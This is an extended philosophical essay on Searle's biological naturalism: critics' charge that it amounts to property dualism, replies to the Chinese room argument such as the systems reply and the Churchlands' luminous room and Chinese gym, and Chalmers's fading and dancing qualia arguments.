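Arias Domínguez considers whether Searle could adopt an interventionist theory of causation, on which, roughly, one thing causes another if manipulating the first would change the second. Such theories allow causes that aren't events, but they require that we could in principle vary the two things independently. We can't do this if the state of the neurons fixes the state of the mind.

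Searle could meet the complaint about properties more directly by talking about the onset of the pain, which is an event and so can be an effect. If the onset comes slightly later than the neuronal firing that causes it, this is ordinary causation, but the pain is then a further event that the firing produces, as fire produces smoke. Searle introduced his comparison with liquidity to avoid treating consciousness this way. If instead the pain begins at the same moment as the firing because it consists in the firing, nothing separate is produced, but pain has been reduced to neurobiology.

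Sepetyi thinks Searle overlooks this choice because he conflates causing with constituting. Searle does mention a constitutive kind of supervenience, on which the lower-level facts make up the higher-level ones, but says that only the causal kind matters for the mind-body problem. Sepetyi replies that materialists and dualists disagree about the constitutive kind. Both can accept that brain processes cause pain in some broad sense, but materialists add that these processes make up the pain. Dualists deny this, and by these definitions Searle sides with them.

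### Is Searle a property dualist?

Several of these critics think that Searle is a property dualist, whatever he calls himself. Kim says that denying that mental properties are reducible is what defines property dualism. Edward Feser (2009) writes in *Searle and property dualism* that Searle's views, once worked out, resemble property dualism more than any other form of dualism. Sosa only wonders whether Searle is a dualist by accident, and suggests that this might not be so bad, because property dualism may be compatible with the scientific view of the world after all.

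Sepetyi, the harshest of these critics, classes the theory as epiphenomenalist property dualism and says that Searle has only changed the vocabulary. He adds that Searle moved even closer to traditional dualism in *Rationality in Action* (2001), which accepts an irreducible self that weighs reasons and makes decisions. Sepetyi finds it absurd to accept such a self and still describe conscious states as states of the brain. But Searle calls his notion of the self purely formal, and he introduced it to explain free and rational action. The case against his account of pain is just as strong without the objection about the self.

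In his article on property dualism, Searle rejects the verdict on several grounds. He denies that there are two fundamental categories of things. He argues that how we divide up the world depends on our interests, and he thinks there is no interesting answer to whether the Florida election results, or the points scored in a football game, are mental or physical. He also denies that irreducibility makes consciousness something "over and above" the brain. The property dualist believes that the brain has a non-physical feature in addition to its neurobiological ones. Searle believes that consciousness is a state that the neuronal system is in, and that the neurons do everything that consciousness does.

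The argument about categories is weak. Sosa suggests that football scores, interest rates and governments may all be combinations of the mental and the physical, which would still leave two basic kinds. Searle himself says that the distinction between subjective and objective marks "different categories of empirical reality". Nagel quotes this remark against him, and also mentions Noam Chomsky's comment that we call something "physical" as soon as we understand it. If that is all the word means, Searle can apply it to consciousness, but a property dualist would have no reason to disagree.

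Searle's denial that consciousness is something over and above the brain is more substantial. It clearly separates him from dualists who think that the mind can interfere with the brain. But it does not separate him from an epiphenomenalist, who also holds that neurons cause consciousness and that consciousness adds nothing to what they do. Searle would have to say that the pain has the neurons' powers, whereas the epiphenomenalist says it has none. That difference is real only if Searle can explain how an irreducible pain comes to have those powers.

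Prata (2012), in *É o naturalismo biológico uma concepção fisicalista?* ("Is biological naturalism a physicalist view?"), describes Searle as a physicalist about particular things, since Searle thinks that only physical things exist. But Searle also accepts the dualists' basic argument that mental properties are irreducible. This combination is close to property dualism as philosophers usually define it.

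Prata nevertheless thinks that the theory can be improved. In *Oscilações entre o reducionismo e o fisicalismo não-redutivo no naturalismo biológico*, he and Maxwell Morais de Lima Filho call Searle's account of the causal powers of consciousness obscure and incoherent, but say that the incoherence is avoidable. It comes from Searle's claim that consciousness and the underlying brain processes have *identical* powers, which leads to reductionism. Prata and Lima Filho recommend Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith's theory that the powers of a mental state are made up of the powers of its physical constituents without being identical to them. In the same way, a rope's strength is made up of the strength of its fibres, and the two do not compete to hold the load. The pain could then have a power to raise the arm that is made up of the powers of many neurons, and Searle would not have to say that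 P is N.

This would improve the theory by removing the rivalry between N and P. But we accept that the strength of the rope is made up of the strength of the fibres because facts about the fibres, and how they are twisted together, entail how much the rope will hold. According to Nagel, Robinson and Chalmers, we have nothing like that entailment for pain. The repaired theory would still need to explain how a pain that does not consist of neural activity can have powers that consist entirely of the powers of neurons.

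## Can a whole system have a mind that none of its parts has?

Searle holds that a brain can feel pain or understand a sentence even though none of its neurons can. His critics ask why he does not accept that the same could be true of other complex systems. They have mostly raised this question about the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980 to argue against strong AI, the view that anything running the right program has a mind.

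### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) took his example from a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people would say that he did not eat the hamburger, although they have not been told this. The program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the computer literally understood the story.

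To test whether running a program is enough to understand a language, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and sits alone in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and rules, in English, for matching the characters by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions. The rules tell him which characters to hand back, and the people outside call these his answers. In time, nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English about English stories equally well, but he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. He has done everything the computer does, so he concludes that a computer cannot understand Chinese just by running the program.

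Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, condensed the argument into three axioms. The first is that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, meaning they handle symbols without regard to what the symbols mean. The second is that minds have contents, or semantics. The third, which he supports with the thought experiment, is that syntax by itself is not enough for semantics. If all three are true, no program is enough for a mind. Searle said that brains are machines that think, and that machines made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might turn out to think too. But he rejected the claim that they *must* think if they run the right program.

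The Chinese room argument is about understanding, whereas biological naturalism is mainly a theory of consciousness. Searle later said the argument's conclusion covered both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the original argument does not directly support a conclusion about consciousness, since a program might create understanding without consciousness.

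### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, Searle should have asked whether the whole system understands Chinese, not just the man. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese characters, and on this view it understands Chinese even though the man does not.

This is an argument from emergence. No neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, yet the speaker does. If the man is to the room what a neuron is to the brain, we should expect him not to understand Chinese, and his ignorance is no evidence about whether the room understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version by the philosopher David Cole, who imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew that its neighbours were squirting neurotransmitters at it. These neurons would find it hard to believe that together they understood English, but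 they would be wrong. The man may be no better placed to judge whether the room understands Chinese.

Searle said he was embarrassed to answer the systems reply because he found it so implausible that a man who understood no Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form a system that did. He asks us to suppose that the man memorises the rules and the characters, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

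Some support for this comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who have argued that a notebook can serve as part of the memory of a man who has trouble remembering things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if abilities can depend on things outside the head in this way, then someone who moves those things inside his head should acquire whatever abilities the larger system had. The man who memorises the rules does acquire the ability to carry on a written conversation in Chinese without the book, but the two sides disagree about whether he, or anything else, thereby understands Chinese.

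Searle's answer also reverses the direction of the inference. In the original story the man is part of the system, and Searle infers from the man's lack of understanding that the whole system lacks it too. After the man memorises the rules, the system is part of him, and Searle infers from the whole man's lack of understanding that the part must lack it. This inference is no more reliable, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks, as when a man's brain weighs three pounds and the man does not. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives a mental example in which something in our minds solves the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. Searle could deny that anything in the catcher literally solves equations, but he would still need a reason why a process inside a man can understand only what the man understands.

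### Two minds in one body

The computer scientist John McCarthy made this objection in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), using the names from Robert Louis Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde. He called the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy holds that Jekyll does, if he meets certain other conditions for understanding. Stevenson's characters seem to take turns with one body, whereas in Searle's example Hyde carries out the program that specifies Jekyll. McCarthy made the point again in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), where he said that the man with the memorised rules does what computers routinely do when they run an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions.

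Cole makes the second mind easier to picture by imagining the conversation in more detail. Schank's program answered a few questions about restaurants, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" Its answers would express someone else's memories and opinions, not Searle's, and perhaps the only part of his character that would affect them is his industriousness. Cole infers that if the program creates somebody who understands Chinese, that person is not Searle, so Searle's failure to understand is irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers also thinks we might regard the room as two mental systems in the same physical space.

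Cole adds that one program might answer questions in Chinese and Korean, with different memories and beliefs in each language. There would then seem to be two minds, and they could not both be identical to the one system that produced them. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. It differs from the systems reply because it attributes understanding to a mind that the running system creates, just as a video game creates characters who differ from one another and from the console.

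Searle had considered a version of this in 1980, on which the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it passed the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, and the adequacy of that test was one of the points in dispute. He added that if a certain kind of input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands things, since at some level of description it processes information too.

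Searle's remark about motive is fair, because the critics' only evidence that Jekyll understands Chinese is that his answers are good. But when Searle says the Chinese subsystem knows only about squiggles, he is describing what the man knows while he runs it, and McCarthy and Cole deny that the man and the subsystem know the same things. The stomach is a weaker objection. Nobody can question a stomach about hamburgers, and a critic who requires a program as rich as the one Cole describes need not count the stomach as running it. Searle answered that outsiders supply the meaning in both cases, which is part of a larger argument that syntax is observer-relative.

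### Powers of the man and powers of the system

Searle had a sharper exchange about levels with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in 1982. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter had reprinted Searle's article in their anthology *The Mind's I*, with a commentary criticising it. Searle reviewed the book, and Dennett wrote to The New York Review of Books to complain that Searle still misunderstood the systems reply.

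Dennett thought that the phrase "bits of paper" made the system sound too small. A program that could pass any Turing test would be enormous, so he suggested picturing the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle had told him in a letter that all the paper in the world would add nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said it would, and that the powers belong to the whole system rather than to the man.

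Dennett had said that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett replied that Searle had chosen a convenient verb, since only the whole person, and no part of him, *enjoys* pizza. He thought it was a mistake to attribute the enjoyment to a part, and the same mistake in reverse to deny that a system understands Chinese because none of its parts does.

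Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that he had never argued in this way. He accepted the distinction between levels but said it made no difference, because the system, like the man, has no way to attach meaning to the symbols. This is better than the argument about memorising the rules, since it applies to the system directly and does not depend on what the man lacks. But it amounts to asserting that the system falls under the third axiom, which says that syntax is not enough for semantics. The man's experience was supposed to persuade us of that axiom, so if his experience shows nothing about the system, Searle needs some other support for it.

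Searle looked for the source of the mind in the causal powers of the brain. *The Mind's I* had claimed that if machines ever have minds, their causal powers will come "not from the substances they are made of, but from their design" and from the programs they run. Searle's review in The New York Review of Books tested this claim on thirst. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin. Angiotensin acts on the hypothalamus and sets off neuron firings that, as far as anyone knows, are a large part of what causes thirst. If the claim is right, the chemistry matters only because it carries out a certain program. So Searle imagined the program running on millions or billions of old beer cans, moved by levers and powered by windmills. The cans bang together in exactly the pattern of the firing neurons, and at the end one pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Strong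 AI implies that this machine is thirsty, not just that it might be for all we know.

Most readers will agree with Searle that his beer-can machine isn't thirsty, and a functionalist can partly agree. Functionalists define thirst as a state that makes a creature want water, look for it and stop drinking when it has had enough. A machine that ends by raising a can does none of this, so it may lack the functional organisation of thirst as well as the chemistry. To test functionalism, Searle would need beer cans that were organised like a whole brain and guided a body, and it is much harder to be sure whether that system would be thirsty.

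In a more revealing case from the review, the connections between a Chinese-speaking woman's neurons are broken, and a tiny, lightning-fast demon in her head makes every connection in the right order. Searle says that if this fully restores the powers of her brain, she obviously understands Chinese. The demon need not know any Chinese. Searle therefore accepts that a system can understand a language even if the agent doing the work inside it does not. He denies that this concedes anything to the systems reply, because the woman still has the causal powers of a human brain, while the systems reply allows a system made of anything at all. He is entitled to say this, but it means that, for him, whether a system understands Chinese depends on whether it has the right causal powers, and not on the ignorance of the man in the room.

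### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but they did not think he had shown it. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), published in the same issue of *Scientific American* as Searle's article, they objected that his third axiom carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the axiom. They then gave an argument of the same form with a false conclusion.

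The argument is set just after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent might have reasoned that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are not enough for luminance. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. To support the claim that forces are not enough for luminance, the opponent describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. On Maxwell's theory the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch-dark.

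Maxwell could reply that the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about a million billion. The opponent would answer that speed is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything that light requires according to the theory. Maxwell could then insist that the room does contain light, but with a wavelength far too long and an intensity far too low for human eyes. He would be right, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. The Churchlands conclude that the dark room proves nothing about light either way. Maxwell needed years of research into whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. Similarly, they say, we can conclude very little from the Chinese room's apparent lack of meaning while we have no good theory of what meaning is.

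They also list earlier failures of imagination. Bishop Berkeley could not see how waves in the air could be sound, and Blake and Goethe could not see how small particles could be light. Searle himself points out that people once thought it impossible for chemistry to explain life.

Searle replied that electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon with causal powers that physicists could investigate, whereas formal symbols have no hidden physical properties to discover and no powers except to bring about the next step of the program when a machine is running it. A defender of strong AI might point to the hardware, which does have physical properties. Searle's own computers gave off heat and hummed, and he admitted that logic does not rule out a computer giving off consciousness too, although he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. But then the physics of the machine would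 produce the consciousness, and strong AI holds that the physics is irrelevant.

The luminous room succeeds as an attack on the *evidence* for the third axiom. Searle effectively admits this in his reply, where he says he takes it to be a logical truth that formal symbols are not the same as mental contents. If it is, the Chinese room illustrates the axiom but does not establish it. But the Churchlands give no reason to believe that symbol manipulation does produce meaning, and they don't claim to. Nobody has anything that connects symbols with meaning as Maxwell's equations connected electricity and magnetism with light.

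### The Chinese gym

The Churchlands' own reason for doubting that the room understands Chinese is that it has the wrong architecture. A conventional computer applies rules to symbols one step at a time, whereas the brain, they say, processes many signals together. The eye, for example, sends it almost a million at once. A neuron's firing rate varies continuously with the signals it receives. Many groups of neurons also send connections back to the groups that feed them, so the brain's activity depends partly on its earlier states.

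Churchland and Churchland describe a simple artificial network that shares some of these features. It has three layers of units. Each unit passes a signal to the units in the next layer, and the strength of each connection determines how much effect the signal has. The network turns one pattern of activity into another, and its designers train it by adjusting the connections until it produces the right pattern for each input. It doesn't use rules for manipulating symbols, so Churchland and Churchland think the Chinese room argument would not apply to it even if the argument were sound.

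Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English. Each man carries out the operations of a node or a connection in the network. Together they correctly answer questions in Chinese, but Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any of the words mean.

Other writers had already imagined crowds of this kind. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as neurons firing when someone is in pain, and he doubted that China would then be in pain.

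The Churchlands made two objections to the gym. The first is that it doesn't matter that nobody in it understands Chinese, since no neuron understands English either. The second is that a gym is much too small. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which average more than a thousand connections each. With one person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection, Searle would need at least 100 trillion people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. If somebody assembled them and copied all the brain's pathways faithfully, the result would be a large, slow and oddly made brain. They say the natural assumption is that it would think, though they admit there is no guarantee.

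We cannot picture a system of the size we are asked to judge. Searle's idea of memorising everything is also far harder to accept at this scale than it was with one rule book. But a system does not become more likely to understand Chinese merely because it needs 10,000 planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Roger Penrose imagined the room enlarged to the size of India and still found it very implausible that the people's calculations could produce an understanding that made no difference to anyone's own consciousness.

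Searle also considered complex systems. In 1980 he discussed a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. He then replaced the computer with a man operating a network of water pipes. Each connection in the network corresponds to a synapse, and the man looks up which valves to open so that the correct answers come out at the end of the pipes. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. He said they had copied only "the formal shadow" of the brain's activity, not its power to produce mental states.

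Searle's main answer to the Churchlands was that a serial machine can compute anything a parallel machine can, one step at a time. When he wrote, programmers usually ran their artificial networks on ordinary serial computers. He concluded that if doing the computation step by step is not enough for a man to understand Chinese, doing the same computation in parallel is not enough for a machine to understand it either.

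The mathematical point is correct, but it shows only that the two machines compute the same function. They can do so in very different ways, and the Churchlands think the way matters. Searle should be sympathetic, since he pointed out in his exchange with Dennett that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on quite different internal principles. Two machines that give the same answers might likewise differ in whether they understand them.

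Searle's position allows that a whole system could have a mind that none of its parts has. When the Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, Searle replied that this was "of course, a possibility" but had nothing to do with computation. He thus concedes that a gigantic crowd could have a mind, and denies only that it would have one *because* it computed a certain function. Since the Churchlands also do not think that computing the right function is enough, their view is closer to Searle's than their articles suggest.

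### Speed and self-organisation

The magnet in the luminous room moves too slowly to produce visible light. Dennett (1987) thinks speed matters to minds as well, and in *Fast Thinking* he calls it "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is.

Dennett illustrates the disadvantage of slowness with beings in a two-dimensional world. On a flat surface, even five things can't all be connected to each other without wires crossing. Signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights, so a flat creature could in principle have a brain as interconnected as ours, but it would be very slow. Serial computers have a similar problem because they do one thing at a time. He cites Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about a million billion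 operations per second, which was 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the day. Dennett also speculated that neurons might use the molecules inside them to compute, so perhaps only a biological brain could be fast enough. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that this would not work, since the effects of single molecules spread too slowly through a cell.

Dennett argues that what a brain is made of matters because it determines how fast the brain can work. He imagines one program running on two machines, the second about a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett therefore accepts that digital computers may never be able to control a body as a human brain does. By Dennett's account, Searle allowed that a running program could in principle control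 a human body in all its activities, and denied only that it would therefore have a mind.

This explains well why the Chinese room would be useless in a real conversation, but it does not show whether the room understands anything. Dennett himself says that only relative speed matters. If everything around us happened a hundred times more slowly, we could think a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing. A man who reads English very slowly still understands it. The Churchlands also assume that their planet-sized brain would think, though extremely slowly.

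In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett said that the only causal powers of the brain that matter to having a mind are its powers to control a body and its behaviour. If Searle believes in other powers, Dennett wants to know where their effects would show up, since a scientist should be able to detect any physical effects. Searle replied that the effects are conscious states, which are real features of the brain, and that two systems can behave alike without both having them. This reply is coherent, but it does not tell a scientist how to find out which systems have the extra powers, even though Searle calls that a testable matter.

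The inventor Ray Kurzweil put more emphasis on how brains and machines come to be organised. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he said that solutions to problems emerge in the brain from the unpredictable interaction of millions of simultaneous, chaotic, self-organising processes, and that we can build machines that work the same way. By contrast, the man in Searle's room follows, line by line, a rule book that somebody wrote in advance. In his chapter of *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, from which Amara Angelica (2001) circulated extracts, Kurzweil also argued that Searle's reasoning would show that the human brain has no understanding.

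Self-organisation explains how a system can acquire a structure that nobody designed, and why it may respond to patterns that nobody could write down as rules, but it does not explain why the system should understand anything. Searle's answer to the Churchlands applies here too. A man could work through the steps of a self-organising network with pencil and paper, including all the changes it makes to its own connections, without learning any Chinese.

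Kurzweil's comparison with the brain is more damaging, at least to the simple version of the argument. A neuron passes on signals without knowing what they are about. If that were enough to rule out understanding in the whole brain, nobody would understand anything. Searle replies that brains do pass signals around according to a formal pattern, but that they also cause mental states through specific biochemical processes. He is again relying on a claim about causal powers that the story of the man in the room does not support.

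### Simulation and duplication

Searle has another argument that does not involve the man. A computer can simulate a fire without burning down the neighbourhood, or a stomach without digesting any pizza, and a pool of ping-pong balls representing water molecules would not get anyone wet. He sees no reason why a simulation of thinking should be different, even one accurate down to the last synapse. He suspects that people make an exception for the mind because they are still dualists at heart and think of it as something abstract, not as part of "the wet and slimy stuff in our heads".

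A simulation can reproduce some kinds of thing but not others. *The Mind's I* asked whether mentality is like milk or like a song. A simulated cow produces no milk, but a song remains the same song whether someone sings it or plays it on a piano. Dennett gave the example of a computer that runs an oil refinery. He said that the computer really controls the refinery rather than simulating control of it.

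Searle would not accept that thinking belongs with these cases. His pocket calculator prints a 9 when he enters 3 × 3, but he says that it has no idea that "3" means 3. He accepts that the result is real but denies that the calculator does any arithmetical thinking. This is consistent, but it shows that the comparison with digestion cannot settle the argument, because whether people find it convincing depends on whether they already think that the mind is like milk or like a song.

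Searle's positive reason for thinking that the mind is like milk is that mental states in the brain have such specific causes. Thirst, for example, depends on a particular peptide acting on particular cells. This explains how human beings come to feel thirsty but leaves open whether something quite different could cause thirst, and Searle agrees that it might. An electric engine can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine if it produces as much power. Similarly, he says, anything that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains, whatever its mechanism.

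Churchland and Churchland ask which of the brain's causal powers a mind needs. An artificial mind presumably does not need all of them, since one is the power to smell bad when rotting. They describe an artificial retina and cochlea that Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology built from electronic circuits, following the anatomy of the cat's retina and the barn owl's inner ear. The devices responded to light and sound in real time, and their output was strikingly similar to that of the natural organs, though they contained no neurochemicals. The Churchlands concede that the artificial retina did not see anything. We can therefore infer from Mead's work that some of the nervous system's processing does not require its chemistry, but not that consciousness doesn't require it.

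### Why exclude this whole?

Searle's own theory makes the systems reply hard for him to dismiss. He says consciousness is an emergent1 feature, which means it depends on how a system's parts affect one another. The man, the rules and the slips of paper also affect one another. If a brain can understand Chinese without any neuron doing so, Searle cannot deny that the room understands Chinese just because none of its parts does. He needs a reason to think that the interactions in the room are the wrong kind to produce understanding.

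Searle has a stronger argument than his Chinese room thought experiment against the claim that running a program is enough to produce a mind. Emergent1 features result from causal interactions among a system's parts. But programmers define a program without mentioning any physical properties, which is why the same program can run on silicon chips or beer cans. A program as such has no causal powers beyond producing its own next step. So if every system that runs the program is to have a mind, the mind cannot come from the causal powers of chips or of cans, and Searle thinks it has no other possible source.

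The weak point in Searle's reply to the Churchlands is that he considers only abstract symbols and the physics of a particular machine, and leaves out functional organisation. Dennett notes in *Fast Thinking* that nobody believes a program can do anything while it lies on a shelf. The dispute is about running programs, and a machine runs a program only if its states cause one another in the right order. Systems that run the same program therefore share a causal organisation, even if they share no materials.

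Some emergent1 features, such as timekeeping, depend mainly on functional organisation. A steel clock can keep time as well as a brass one. The liquidity of water depends much more on what its molecules are like. Searle compares consciousness with liquidity or digestion, while his opponents compare it with something closer to timekeeping. Emergence fits both comparisons equally well, so we cannot use it to decide between them. Searle later argued that a program is not even a real feature of a physical system, since somebody has to interpret the system as running it. If that were true, it would give him the separate reason he needs to reject his opponents' comparison.

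To refute strong AI, Searle needs a system that runs the right program without understanding. The man in the room is not a clear example, because he may be only part of the system that runs the program. But supporters of strong AI also need a reason to believe that the whole system does understand. The philosopher Michael Shaffer has argued that understanding emerges from complex manipulation of symbols in at least some possible worlds, but anyone who accepts Searle's third axiom as a logical truth will deny that there are any such worlds. The other reason offered is that the system gives the right answers. The Churchlands agree with Searle that right answers are not enough, and like him they want to know what goes on inside the machine.

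## Would consciousness survive if the organisation were kept and the neurons replaced?

A Chinese room or a gym full of people looks nothing like a brain, so our intuitions about them may reflect their strangeness more than their organisation. A fairer test would start with a conscious person and change only what their brain is made of, one small part at a time, while the parts kept affecting one another as before. Others used this idea against Searle before Chalmers developed it into the strongest positive argument that organisation is what matters.

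### Chips and a demon

In a 1980 commentary on Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing more and more of the cells in your brain with chips, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. You would go on speaking just as you do now. But Pylyshyn took Searle to believe that intentionality depends on the brain's material, in which case your words would at some point stop meaning anything to you and become noises that the circuits caused you to make. Pylyshyn found this astonishing, and he asked whether the material that mattered was groups of cells, single neurons, protein molecules or atoms. He thought that somebody could simulate whatever level Searle chose with something else.

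Searle replied that he had never claimed to prove that chips could not have intentionality. He considered it a testable question whether silicon could take over the electrochemical work of a damaged brain, and he was still as cautious in *Scientific American* ten years later. This position is reasonable, but it does not answer Pylyshyn, because it leaves open what the chips might lack if they do to one another everything that neurons do.

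In the same set of commentaries, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined a demon that stands in for the connections between a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle later discussed this demon in his review of *The Mind's I*. Haugeland thought that the speaker would still understand Chinese, although her neurons would no longer have the right causal powers and the demon, who understands only English, would have them instead.

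Searle answered that the neurons still have their powers and just need some help. If someone has to wake him in the morning by massaging his head, he said, it doesn't follow that his brain cannot produce consciousness. He added a more general rule that an intervention preserves the mind if it works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes of mental states and not just describe them. A computer that prints out a list of neuron firings does not preserve the mind under this rule. The rule's implications are much less clear for Pylyshyn's chips, which do send signals to the cells around them. Searle could point out that the demon leaves every neuron in place while the surgeons remove them. But he would then have to explain why the inside of a neuron matters if the links between neurons do not.

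### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to show that the inside of a neuron matters only through its effects on the rest of the system. He first defines functional organisation more exactly, by specifying how many components a system has, how many states each component can be in, how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on those states.

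Any system has many organisations, depending on how finely we divide it. For example, we could describe a brain as two hemispheres that affect each other. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks that a description at the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. Two systems that share such an organisation and are in corresponding states are *functional isomorphs*. Someone who is awake and their sleeping twin are not functional isomorphs, because their states differ. The principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind.

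Chalmers admits that many people find this hard to believe of the population of China or a set of water pipes. But it is just as hard to believe that 100 billion neurons could produce consciousness, and they do. He therefore looks for an argument that does not depend on how odd a system seems. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, and Chalmers calls his first argument "fading qualia". It runs as follows:

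1. Assume that the principle is false, and that a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons could share Chalmers's functional organisation without having any experiences.
2. Link the two by a series of small changes. Surgeons replace one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny devices convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and convert its output back again. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron and let the two chips communicate directly. They continue until no neurons are left.
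3. The organisation, and therefore the behaviour, stays the same throughout. Experience is rich at the start and, by assumption, absent at the end.
4. Experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanishes suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump of that kind.
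5. If experience fades, there is somebody in the middle of the series whose experiences are faint. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms, complains about the noise and says that his head is throbbing. In fact he sees a faded pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge.
6. Joe is conscious and rational, and his mind works as well as Chalmers's does. It is very implausible that such a person could be wrong about everything he is experiencing.
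7. So experience probably does not fade, and the robot is conscious after all.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that Joe could not be so badly mistaken. Chalmers grants that there is no contradiction in the idea of Joe, and argues only that we have good reason to think no such person could exist in the actual world. Experience does fade when we fall asleep, but our functioning changes too, and a drowsy person does not believe that he is wide awake. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers says that something has gone wrong with the way they form beliefs, whereas nothing has gone wrong with Joe.

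Chalmers also denies that he is repeating the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to stop it being a heap. That puzzle relies on ignoring borderline cases, whereas Chalmers accepts that there could be a continuum between full consciousness and none. He objects to the cases in the middle because of what Joe would have to believe.

The argument extends to some versions of the Chinese room. Tiny people, rather than chips, could replace the neurons and then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. Chalmers thinks that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, the system has experiences, although the person running it does not share them. This gives supporters of the systems reply a reason to credit the whole system with a mind without relying, as they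 had to before, on its giving the right answers. But the argument applies only to a room that reproduces a brain's organisation in detail, which a room following a program for answering questions about restaurants does not do.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the robot is conscious, it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. The case of Joe cannot exclude this, because the people in the middle of the series could see various shades of purple, as vividly as anyone, without being badly wrong about anything. Chalmers therefore gives another argument, which he considers more powerful:

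1. Assume that a functional isomorph of Chalmers made of silicon sees blue where he sees red.
2. Build the same series and compare the systems in which surgeons have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences.
3. To keep the example simple, suppose that these two systems are Chalmers and someone called Bill. They differ only in one circuit, which consists of neurons in Chalmers and of silicon in Bill.
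4. Install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the silicon to the rest of his brain.
5. When somebody flips the switch to silicon, Chalmers becomes almost exactly like Bill, so the apple on his desk turns from red to blue. If they flip it back and forth, the colours "dance" before his eyes.
6. His functional organisation is the same in either position. He does not start or exclaim, and his attention does not wander.
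7. It is extremely implausible that a rational person could pay full attention to such a change and fail to notice it. So functional isomorphs probably do not differ in this way.

One could use the same switch against the claim that silicon produces no experience at all, with the apple's colour alternating between vivid and dull. Chalmers admits that a few possibilities escape the argument. An isomorph that ran much faster or slower than a brain could not exchange circuits with it, so a difference in speed might conceivably change the colours it experiences. A switch between two very similar shades might also go unnoticed. He sees little reason to adopt a theory that relies on these exceptions.

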